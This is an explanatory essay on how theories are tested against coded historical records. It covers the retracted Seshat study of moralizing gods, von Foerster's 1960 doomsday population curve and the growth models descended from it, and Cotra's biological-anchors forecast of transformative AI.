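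The team measured social complexity with 51 variables, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. These tend to rise together, so one combined score captured about three quarters of the variation. The score runs from 0, for a society in Illinois around 400 BC, to 1, for China around 1900. The team coded moralizing gods as present if people believed in a creator god who enforces human morality, or in any supernatural punishment for unfairness, failure to reciprocate or disloyalty to the group.

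Twenty of the 30 regions had a belief in moralizing gods before colonial powers could introduce one, the earliest being Egypt around 2800 BC. In the twelve of those regions with complexity scores from both before and after the belief appeared, complexity rose over five times faster before it than after. In ten of the twelve, the belief appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, or roughly a million people, which Whitehouse and his colleagues called the "megasociety" threshold. They concluded that moralizing gods did not create large societies, though they may have helped to hold multi-ethnic empires together.

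The comparison of growth rates has a weakness, though a smaller one than the problem the critics found. A score that can't exceed 1 has to grow more slowly as it nears that limit, whatever people believe, so some of the contrast would probably appear around any event that happens late in a society's growth.

### What the critics found in the data

Bret Beheim of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and fourteen colleagues, including Norenzayan, whose hypothesis was at stake, criticized the study in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021). They counted 801 observations in the study's statistical tests, each describing one region in one century. Seshat's entry on moralizing gods was "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for 490 of them, or 61%.

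Their supplement explains how missing data came to be treated as evidence that gods were absent. Before the regression, which related the presence of gods to complexity, one line of code replaced every missing value with a zero, meaning "absent". The before-and-after comparison had the same problem, but it was harder to see. The code kept only the centuries in which gods were known to be present, took the earliest as their "first appearance", and so treated every earlier century as one without them. The published letter mentioned neither step.

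Beheim and colleagues point out that Seshat held only 12 known absences of moralizing gods. Recoding the gaps as absences raised the total to 502, so about 98% of the "absences" in the regression were really missing data. In eleven of the twelve regions, every observation before the first appearance of moralizing gods was blank. The exception was a single century in China's Middle Yellow River valley, and other historians dispute that entry. The blanks were also not random, since 382 of the 390 observations with complexity scores below 0.4 were blank. The study's picture of small societies without moralizing gods therefore came almost entirely from the rule for filling gaps.

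Beheim and his colleagues then reran the regression with three standard treatments of missing data. They dropped the blanks, filled them by sampling from the known observations, or treated presence and absence as equally likely. Each time, moralizing gods became probable at complexity scores far below the megasociety threshold. By these estimates, they emerged some 600 to 1,400 years before Seshat's first record of them.

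This reversal is weaker evidence for the Big Gods hypothesis than it looks. Without the 490 blanks, 299 of the remaining 311 observations are "present". A model fitted to those cases will predict moralizing gods nearly everywhere, and only eight of the observations come from small societies. The reanalysis shows that the result depended on how the blanks were treated, but it can't establish what people believed in the cases left blank.

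### A small invented example

Suppose two valleys grow at the same pace, and writing reaches both in the fifth century of the series. People in the North valley believe in moralizing gods from the second century on, but people in the South valley begin to only in the fifth, after the population has passed a million.

| Century | Population of each valley | Belief in North | Belief in South | Database entry for both | Entry after recoding |
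|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | No | No | Blank | Absent |
| 2 | 20,000 | Yes | No | Blank | Absent |
| 3 | 200,000 | Yes | No | Blank | Absent |
| 4 | 1,200,000 | Yes | No | Blank | Absent |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | Yes | Yes | Present | Present |
| 6 | 1,600,000 | Yes | Yes | Present | Present |

Belief in the gods and a population of one million came in opposite orders in the two valleys, but the records are the same. Recoding the blanks as "absent" dates the belief to after the population reached one million in both valleys, which is right for South and wrong for North. North's population then appears to grow 300-fold before the belief began and 7% after, when it actually grew fourfold before and 80-fold after. Dropping the blanks instead leaves two rows, both marked "present", and an analyst might conclude that people had always believed in such gods. The record shows only that the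 belief began in the fifth century or earlier.

A lack of records is strong evidence that a society had no moralizing gods only if belief in them would probably have left a record. Suppose a society is initially 50% likely to have had such gods. If a village without writing would leave no trace of them 95% of the time, finding no trace lowers that probability only to 49%. If a well-documented empire would leave no trace only 10% of the time, finding none lowers it to 9%. The 2019 analysis treated every blank as a certain absence, which assumes that any society with moralizing gods would have left a record of them.

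### Records that start late

Even when Seshat firmly codes a belief as "present", the date is only the latest at which the belief could have started. Before a belief enters Seshat, people have to adopt it, someone has to write it down in enough detail, the text has to survive, scholars have to decipher it, and a research assistant has to find their work. Each step can only make the recorded date later. Beheim and his colleagues call this delay forward bias. It distorts the order of events because social complexity leaves traces such as monuments and coins, which archaeologists can date without texts. In the 2019 data, moralizing gods first appear in Hawaii when Europeans arrive and write about them.

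Whitehouse and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They pointed out that writing preceded moralizing gods in nine of the twelve regions, by an average of 400 years, so scribes had time to mention such gods earlier. This is a fair but partial reply, because early scribes may have written little about belief, and little of what they wrote may survive.

The critics tested how much the dates mattered by moving each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data. This reversed the result, changing the test statistic from −4.87 (faster growth before the gods appeared) to 3.44 (faster growth after they appeared).

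A single century could do this because complexity rose by an average of 39% in the hundred years just before the recorded appearance of moralizing gods, against about 7% per century earlier. In several regions the jump was an artefact of conquest. Seshat's population figure for the Deccan, in India, was 20,000 in 400 BC, 18 million a century later, and 20,000 again a century after that, because an empire had briefly ruled the region and the team assigned it the whole empire's population. The empire's gods arrived at the same time, but the analysis counted the jump as growth that came before them.

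In six of the twelve regions, moralizing gods had come from outside, through conquest or contact. Patrick Savage, who had run the original statistics, thought the one-century shift made no sense there, since moving the date back puts Buddhism in Japan a century before anyone brought it. In a 2019 blog post, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, he redid the test for the other six regions. A 100-year shift reversed the result in none of them, a 300-year shift in two, and a 500-year shift in three.

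The published critique took up this objection. For the same six regions, Beheim and his colleagues found no significant difference between growth before and after the gods on the original dates, and a reversal when they moved the dates back by 300 years. So the two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about how long after a belief began it was first recorded, and Seshat has no information on that. Savage calls 500 years an extremely large margin of error, but it doesn't seem so large for a belief that people may have held long before anyone nearby could write.

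### Retraction and retake

The critics had posted a first version within weeks. Its title, *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019), made a bolder claim than their *Nature* paper two years later, which said only that the treatment of missing data had determined the conclusions. *Nature* took about 21 months to accept the critique, according to Retraction Watch (2021), a site that follows withdrawn papers. Beheim told the site that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the failure to report how much data was missing.

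The authors retracted the letter in July 2021. In their notice, they accepted that they should have labelled the early centuries "absent" or "inferred absent" in the database, instead of labelling them "unknown" and converting them during the analysis. In other words, they thought they had grounds for inferring absence but had failed to record them. They added that refined data still strongly supported their original conclusions, but that the changes were too large for a correction.

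Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) published the new analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, as a "retake". They enlarged the database, changed the statistical method, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods appeared.

The team repaired the data mostly by writing out its reasons. It wrote 210 pages of narrative about the religions concerned and justified each inferred code in 219 pages of tables, Seshat Databank's *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward Reviewed Data Tables*. For the Paris Basin from 3200 BC to 27 BC, for example, the team inferred that morality between people was not the main concern of religion, since no known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe had that focus. It also inferred that people there in that period expected the gods to punish individual wrongdoers, because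 oath formulas across the Indo-European languages suggest an ancient fear of punishment for oath-breaking. It left the entry for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta as "unknown".

This is an improvement, because specialists can now dispute a particular judgement, whereas before there was only a line of code. But a single judgement still covers three thousand years in the Paris Basin. As a rule, the team extends an absence attested at one date backwards until there are signs of rapid change, such as conquest or migration. The rule is based on the observation that culture usually changes slowly, which is plausible, but researchers can check it only where records exist.

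The new codes also bear out some of the critics' suspicions. Hawaii now has some moralizing punishment from AD 1000, centuries before Europeans arrived. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) describe the codes in *Big Gods and big science*, their reply to commentators. Of the older local religions they list in their regions, nine had no moralizing punishment and sixteen had a limited form of it. They don't think this threatens their conclusion, because they distinguish a little supernatural punishment from a religion mainly concerned with how people treat each other. On average, the limited form appears about a thousand years before such a religion.

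### What remains disputed

Early versions of the Big Gods hypothesis held that small societies had no such gods, while some later supporters describe a gradual widening of the gods' powers and concerns. The retake is strong evidence against the idea that fully moralizing religion set off the growth of states. It is weaker evidence against a gradual version, in which modest beliefs and modest growth reinforce each other, because most of the early stages fall in the centuries with the poorest records.

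In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) argue that how these beliefs emerged and what drove their emergence remain unresolved. Benjamin Purzycki was also one of the 2021 critics. He and his co-authors object that the database replaced missing values with "inferred absences" that aren't based on ethnographic or archaeological evidence. They also use a simulation to argue that regressions of this kind can't establish causes. Turchin and his colleagues reply that these critics ignored the published justifications and that the simulation makes false assumptions about how the data arise. Turchin considers the other five commentaries on the team's work quite positive.

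In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues questioned how much specialists had taken part in the coding and warned that the method could permanently alienate the specialists whose help it needs. One of their corrections dated moralizing gods in China a century earlier, to the late Shang dynasty. Savage replied that China's score was already above the threshold by then and that its result stayed the same.

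### Several theories, one dataset

Refuting one theory gives little evidence about which other theory is right, so the Seshat team then compared the Big Gods hypothesis with its rivals. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested five ideas on the same regions and centuries. They scored each society's moralizing religion on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether punishment fell on the guilty individual and whether the gods also punished rulers. A society with all seven features scores 1, and each absent feature halves the score.

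They then predicted each region's score from conditions a century earlier:

B(now) = a + b·B(last century) + c·N + h·L + g₁X₁ + g₂X₂ + … + error

Here B is the score for moralizing religion, N is the score among neighbours, with nearer ones counting for more, and L is the score among societies with related languages. The Xs are the rival causes, also measured a century earlier. Including the previous century's score, N and L keeps the team from attributing to a cause what a society inherited or borrowed. The team kept the combination of causes that fitted best after a penalty for each added term. They then swapped the roles, using moralizing religion to predict complexity.

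| Hypothesis | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moralizing gods make societies more complex | Score for moralizing religion | −0.038 on complexity, not significant |
| War favours cohesive societies and their religions | Cavalry; military technology | 0.095 and 0.052 on religion |
| Affluence makes religion moral | Crop yields | 0.095 on religion, strongest at middling yields |
| Scarcity makes religion moral | Climate and environment | Weak and uncertain |
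| Herders need gods who protect livestock | Reliance on herding | 0.031 on religion |

The coefficients are standardized, so their sizes can be compared within each regression. The best model of religion does not include complexity. On this evidence, neither complexity nor moralizing religion causes the other, and they go together because war and farming drive both. Turchin and colleagues also found that moralizing religion rose about 300 years, on average, after a society passed 200,000 people. They report that the main results held when they dropped every row with an uncertain code, a check that the 2019 letter lacked.

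This is closer to the comparison between theories that Turchin called for in 2011, and the results could have counted against his own ideas. They didn't, but he had argued for years that war, and mounted war in particular, built large states, and his team chose the measures. The comparison also somewhat favored cavalry over moralizing religion, because beliefs, unlike swords, forts and horse gear, do not survive in the ground, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of a poorly measured cause. The team concedes that the true driver could be something else that went along with warfare, and that there is little direct evidence linking militarization to these beliefs.

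Turchin gathered the wider Seshat programme into a book, *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025). Walter Scheidel, a Stanford historian of the premodern world, welcomes its ambition in a review essay, *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), but declines to judge its substance. He is more interested in who reads such work. He checked the twenty most recent citations of each of several of Turchin's books and found almost none by historians. He blames historians for their indifference and Turchin's field for doing little to reach them. He also thinks the Inca are a case that needs a historian. Turchin's explanation of large states relies on horses, but the Inca built a vast and diverse empire without them, and Scheidel finds the appeal to llamas inadequate. The Inca were also an awkward case in the 2019 study. Of the societies in its ten regions that passed the megasociety threshold, only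 the Inca had no moralizing gods of their own.

Scheidel hopes AI will make such work accessible to historians with little quantitative training. The commentaries on the 2022 paper show the need, since the historian Alan Strathern admitted in them that he could not examine its regressions. Turchin's team complained that statisticians dismiss codes they aren't qualified to assess. If few people can check both the codes and the statistics, errors in how the codes are used in the statistics can easily survive review, as the recoded blanks did in 2019.

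### Testing a theory on coded records

Beheim's group was able to find the problem because the 2019 team shared its data and code. A few simple precautions would have revealed it sooner. Anyone testing a theory on coded records can publish the number of blanks next to the number of known cases, and fix the rule for handling blanks before running the analysis. They can then run it twice, first counting every blank for the theory and then counting every blank against it. If the result changes, as it would have here, the records can't settle the question until someone finds independent grounds for filling the gaps. They can also test the dates by moving each "first appearance" back by a plausible delay.

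Theories of AI also rely on records that people compiled for other reasons. The first published demonstration of an ability shows that a system had it by that date, but a laboratory may have seen it earlier without publishing it. A database of accidents omits those that nobody noticed or reported, so a year without entries may have had no accidents, or few people may have been looking for them.

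## The population curve that predicted infinity in November 2026

In *Doomsday*, three engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to world population since the time of Christ and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Anyone could check the theory because it came with a date. That day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive.

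The exact day was a joke. It was the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). But the curve was serious, and some economists and AI forecasters still use models descended from it to argue that growth could speed up enormously.

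### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A population with constant birth and death rates grows exponentially. If N is the number of people, t is time and a is the growth rate, then

dN/dt = aN, which gives N = N₀e^(at)

Such a population doubles at fixed intervals, about every 35 years at 2% annual growth. It eventually becomes enormous but remains finite on any given date.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle. Flies compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People talk to each other and form coalitions, until the whole species in effect plays as one team against nature, and a bigger team may play better. The engineers therefore let the growth rate rise with population. In the simplest version the rate is aN instead of a, and the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population:

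dN/dt = aN²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on some date T, so 1/N = a(T − t), and therefore

N = C/(T − t), where C = 1/a

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the population doubles each time the years left until T halve. If T is 64 years away, the first doubling takes 32 years, the second 16 and the third 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

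The engineers collected 24 estimates of past population and let the data choose the date, the constant and the exponent. They got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. It typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" added that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows only that the early part of the curve pointed to roughly the same date as the whole curve, not that the forecast was right, because nobody had yet seen what a population does as the date approaches.

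### When the curve broke

For 1960, 66.87 years before the predicted date, the formula gives 179 billion divided by 66.87^0.99, or 2.8 billion people. For 2020, 6.87 years before that date, it gives almost 27 billion. The table compares the formula with the population figures that the economist Michael Kremer later used, plus the figure for 2020.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth since the row above | Actual yearly growth |
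|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | | |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Writers disagree about when the formula failed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says it held until the 1990s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says it began only a few years after 1960. The table explains most of the disagreement. In the 1950s and 1960s, population grew faster than the formula required, and it stayed above the predicted level for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still above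 that level in 1994, halfway to the date.

But the theory's central claim was that the growth rate would rise with population. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. In 1990, thirty years after the formula was published, its predicted total was still within 6% of the actual population, even though its central claim had stopped being true more than two decades earlier. The failure showed up much sooner in the growth rate than in the total. Even plain exponential growth at the 1960s rate of 2% would have given a better estimate for 2020, about 10 billion.

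The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With a date of 2032, the late end of the engineers' range, the curve would put about 33 billion people on Earth today.

The population stopped following the curve because birth rates fell. Von Foerster and his colleagues had argued that technology would keep pace with population, so that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They thought only deliberate control could prevent this, by keeping families to an average of just over two children, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on large families. The world average is now a little over two, and in most countries parents chose smaller families without compulsion as they became richer and better educated.

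Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected limits to intervene. The paper's subtitle does say that population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" for the past two thousand years. That is a fair defence of the engineers, who plainly didn't expect an infinite population, but a weak defence of the forecast. The forecast assumes the same curve that it predicts, so it can't be wrong. Popper asked what would make a trend stop, and the engineers' only answers were a control mechanism or some Malthusian limit.

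Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, moved the date to 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted the singularity as an abrupt change of regime instead of literal infinity. They knew that the growth rate had already peaked around 1970 and treated this as the curve rounding off some eighty years early. If the curve can round off that early, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their theory. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) makes a riskier prediction, replacing the infinity with a population peak in 2030, followed by decline. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), so one of these two forecasts should look clearly wrong within a decade or so.

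### More people, more ideas

Demographers complained that the 1960 equation was not based on a model of society. Kremer built one from two assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

The first is about ideas. If one farmer uses a plough, another can't use the same plough, but both can use the idea of a plough. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. With A for the level of technology and g for the average person's inventiveness,

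(dA/dt)/A = gN

The second assumption comes from Malthus. For most of history, when better farming raised incomes, more children survived, until there were so many mouths that income per head fell back to where it had been. Better technology therefore produced more people, not richer ones. If labour's weight in production is α, then

(dN/dt)/N = (1/(1 − α)) × (dA/dt)/A

With α at two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. Combining the two equations makes the growth rate of population proportional to population, which gives von Foerster's curve.

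Kremer's version also explains why population growth stopped following the curve. People can reproduce only so fast. Once technology improves faster than that, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Kremer wrote this two decades after growth had begun to slow, so he didn't predict the slowdown. But he drew on separate studies of income and fertility instead of just adjusting the curve to fit, which makes his revision better than moving the predicted date.

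He first tested the theory on world population from a million years ago to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, close to the 0.56 that the 1960 formula implies. His second test is more interesting because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a long series of estimates. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted, and the rising sea cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger places had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

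By 1500, just after Europeans reached the Americas, the regions' levels of technology followed the order of their initial populations, as the theory requires. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four regions still inhabited falling into this order would be one in 24.

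He then went further and used the model to calculate densities.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. To match the Old World, Kremer had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his first test. He acknowledges both problems and attributes them partly to poor figures for 10,000 BC.

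The ranking is the stronger result, but the one-in-24 figure overstates it because it compares the theory only with pure chance. A larger land mass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to farm. A theory built on those facts would predict the same order, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is close to 1. The test also wasn't blind, since Kremer cites Jared Diamond's earlier article attributing Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. Still, the ranking could have come out differently, which would have counted against the theory.

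### From people to output

In Kremer's loop, richer societies eventually stop turning new ideas into more people, but they may still turn them into more machines and research. David Roodman therefore studied the value of everything the world produces instead of population in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving.

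Robert Solow's standard model of growth avoids infinity by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman removes that assumption and lets people invest part of their output in technology, as they do in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows from 2 units to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36, and growth keeps accelerating in this way.

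Roodman then fitted a simple equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Growth is exponential when B is 0 and follows the simple hyperbola when B is 1. For any B above 0, output reaches infinity on a finite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 and added random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. Output in the model still reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

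Roodman tested the model more severely than von Foerster's group had tested theirs. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated thousands of possible next values, and checked where the real figure fell among them. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. The four most recent figures, from 1990 on, were all low compared with the simulations. So the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated growth in recent decades, as he acknowledges.

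The forecast can be tested before 2047. With B at 0.55 and the explosion in 2047, world output should be growing by about 9% a year now, but it is growing by about 3%. Roodman's line passes $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of nearly 11% a year from 2019. The random shocks allow for bad decades, so slow growth today doesn't refute the forecast. But the population curve suggests watching the growth rate first, and so far that rate counts against the forecast.

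Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and could spike or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. In one version of his model, he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, and the explosion turned into a crash.

### How much of the past is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, criticized the data. He found that Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's output figures are also speculative. His starting value of $1.6 billion is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person a year, the usual figure for bare subsistence. The compilers of the most popular population series joked that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

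Garfinkel also thinks the figures, even taken at face value, don't clearly show a hyperbola before modern times. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population up to 1700, B could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. Growth did speed up around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that this could have been a one-off change from an economy of muscle and farmland to one of fuel, factories and organised research, rather than part of an older trend.

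Paul Christiano, who had commented on a draft, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he thought that discarding them mostly returns the argument to where it started, because a single accelerating process is simpler than a series of separate growth rates with jumps between them, and growth did accelerate in the centuries with decent records. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same in those records. This seems right, and since the figures that could settle the dispute are largely guesses, the curve can't show which of them is correct.

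Roodman replied under Garfinkel's essay that Garfinkel mostly rejects B = 1, when any B above 0 is enough for an explosion. He also objects that a claim such as "growth tended to be roughly proportional to output" can't be proved wrong, because nobody has said how large the departures may be. And he doubts that a history of sudden jumps is any more reassuring. The economist Robin Hanson, who sees the past as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, concluded that another jump could come within a century and that the economy might then double in days or weeks. But two or three past jumps are a very small sample for forecasting the next one.

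### The argument for explosive growth from AI

In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a historical loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Falling birth rates broke the link from output to people. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, companies could add researchers by buying chips, and the loop would close again. Some readers of Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) drew the same conclusion from the end of the population trend. Karnofsky thinks the historical data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, and says he is far from confident.

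The failure of the 1960 formula refutes the idea that hyperbolic population growth is a law. It also makes a good historical fit much weaker evidence for a forecast. The curve matched two thousand years of estimates to within about 7%, but its essential feature proved wrong eight years after publication, so a similar fit to world output is little reason to expect output to explode around 2047.

The failed prediction doesn't refute Kremer's claim that more inventors produce more ideas. That claim is compatible with everything that has happened since 1968, because it was the link from income to births that failed. Anyone who predicts an explosion from AI is relying on a replacement for that link, and the evidence for the replacement has to come from the present, not from estimates of ancient populations. The replacement fails if AI researchers run short of something that money can't quickly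 buy, such as electricity or time for experiments, or if new ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows. Economists can look for the result in productivity figures, and AI companies can measure how much their own systems speed up research.

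## The compute-based forecast known as biological anchors

In 2020, the year Roodman published his model of world output, his colleague Ajeya Cotra tried a different way of forecasting when powerful AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation a developer would need to train such a system, and when a developer could afford it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its estimates on biology because the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined it as AI that makes world economic growth ten times faster, raising it from about 3% a year to about 30%.

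Her median date was 2052, which now looks late to most people who forecast AI. She published each input separately, so they have been able to work out why.

### The anchors

Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The most expensive training run in any paper published by 2020 produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The run took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

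Cotra's lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. People take about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach their peak, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold because machines learn less efficiently than children. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes.

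The evolution anchor is the total computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, running at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The neural-network anchors start from the machines instead. They estimate what it would cost to train a network as powerful as the brain with the methods of 2020:

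training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the network performs for each second of experience. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, to allow for a design less efficient than the brain's. D is the number of training examples. A network with that F would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Judging from earlier language models, a network of that size would need about 10¹³ examples.

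The effective horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It is the number of seconds of experience in each example, or roughly how long a system has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change improved it. H is about a second for predicting the next word but might be years for learning to do scientific research. Cotra therefore split the anchor into a short horizon (up to 17 minutes), a medium one (up to 12 days) and a long one (up to 32 years).

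The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that can grow large brains, and engineers might do something similar.

The weights in the table are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is about right. The median amounts come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

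| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷–10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor got only 5% of the weight, largely because if so little computation were enough, a rich company could already have bought it and made a fortune, and none had.

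### From computation to a date

Cotra uses three trends to turn these amounts into dates. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the draft in the Alignment Newsletter, she assumes that better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra also limits how far algorithms and prices can improve.

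The forecast gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and thought reasonable people could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

A simplified version shows how the trends combine. Suppose that in 2025 the largest affordable run falls short by ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. If prices and algorithmic requirements each halve every 2.5 years, each contributes a factor of 1.32 a year. Spending that doubles every two years contributes 1.41. Together they give

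1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.46 a year, and 10 / log₁₀(2.46) ≈ 26 years

so the gap closes around 2051. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead, the combined factor is 5.6 and the gap closes in about 13 years, around 2038.

An anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the first date by only 2.6 years, but an error in a yearly rate compounds for as long as the gap lasts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out in February 2022 that Cotra had put most of her effort into the anchors and relatively little into the rates.

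### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, attacked the approach in an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He called biology-based dates a trick that never works. He argued that a brain and a program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The computation an AI developer needs depends on what the developer knows, and nobody yet knows how to build such an AI. A forecaster can also choose the brain's speed, a lifetime's learning or the whole of evolution as the benchmark. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec chose the brain's speed and expected machines to match it around 2010. The choice of benchmark largely fixes the date, however rigorous the arithmetic that follows looks.

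Cotra's own table partly supports this. The lifetime and evolution anchors are at least 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take more than 30 years to cross at the slower rates in the example.

One reply is that Cotra combined several anchors. In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. That makes the forecast stable, but it is still an average of guesses, and Alexander admits that the middle may have been good luck.

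In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended the method differently. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he read the model as an estimate of when brute force would be enough, a date that a cleverer method could only bring forward. This is a sensible way to use the model, but it makes the forecast harder to score. If transformative AI arrived early, the bound would still hold, while Cotra's published probabilities would score badly. She gave about 8% to the years before 2030, so an arrival in 2029 would give her forecast a Brier score of 0.85.

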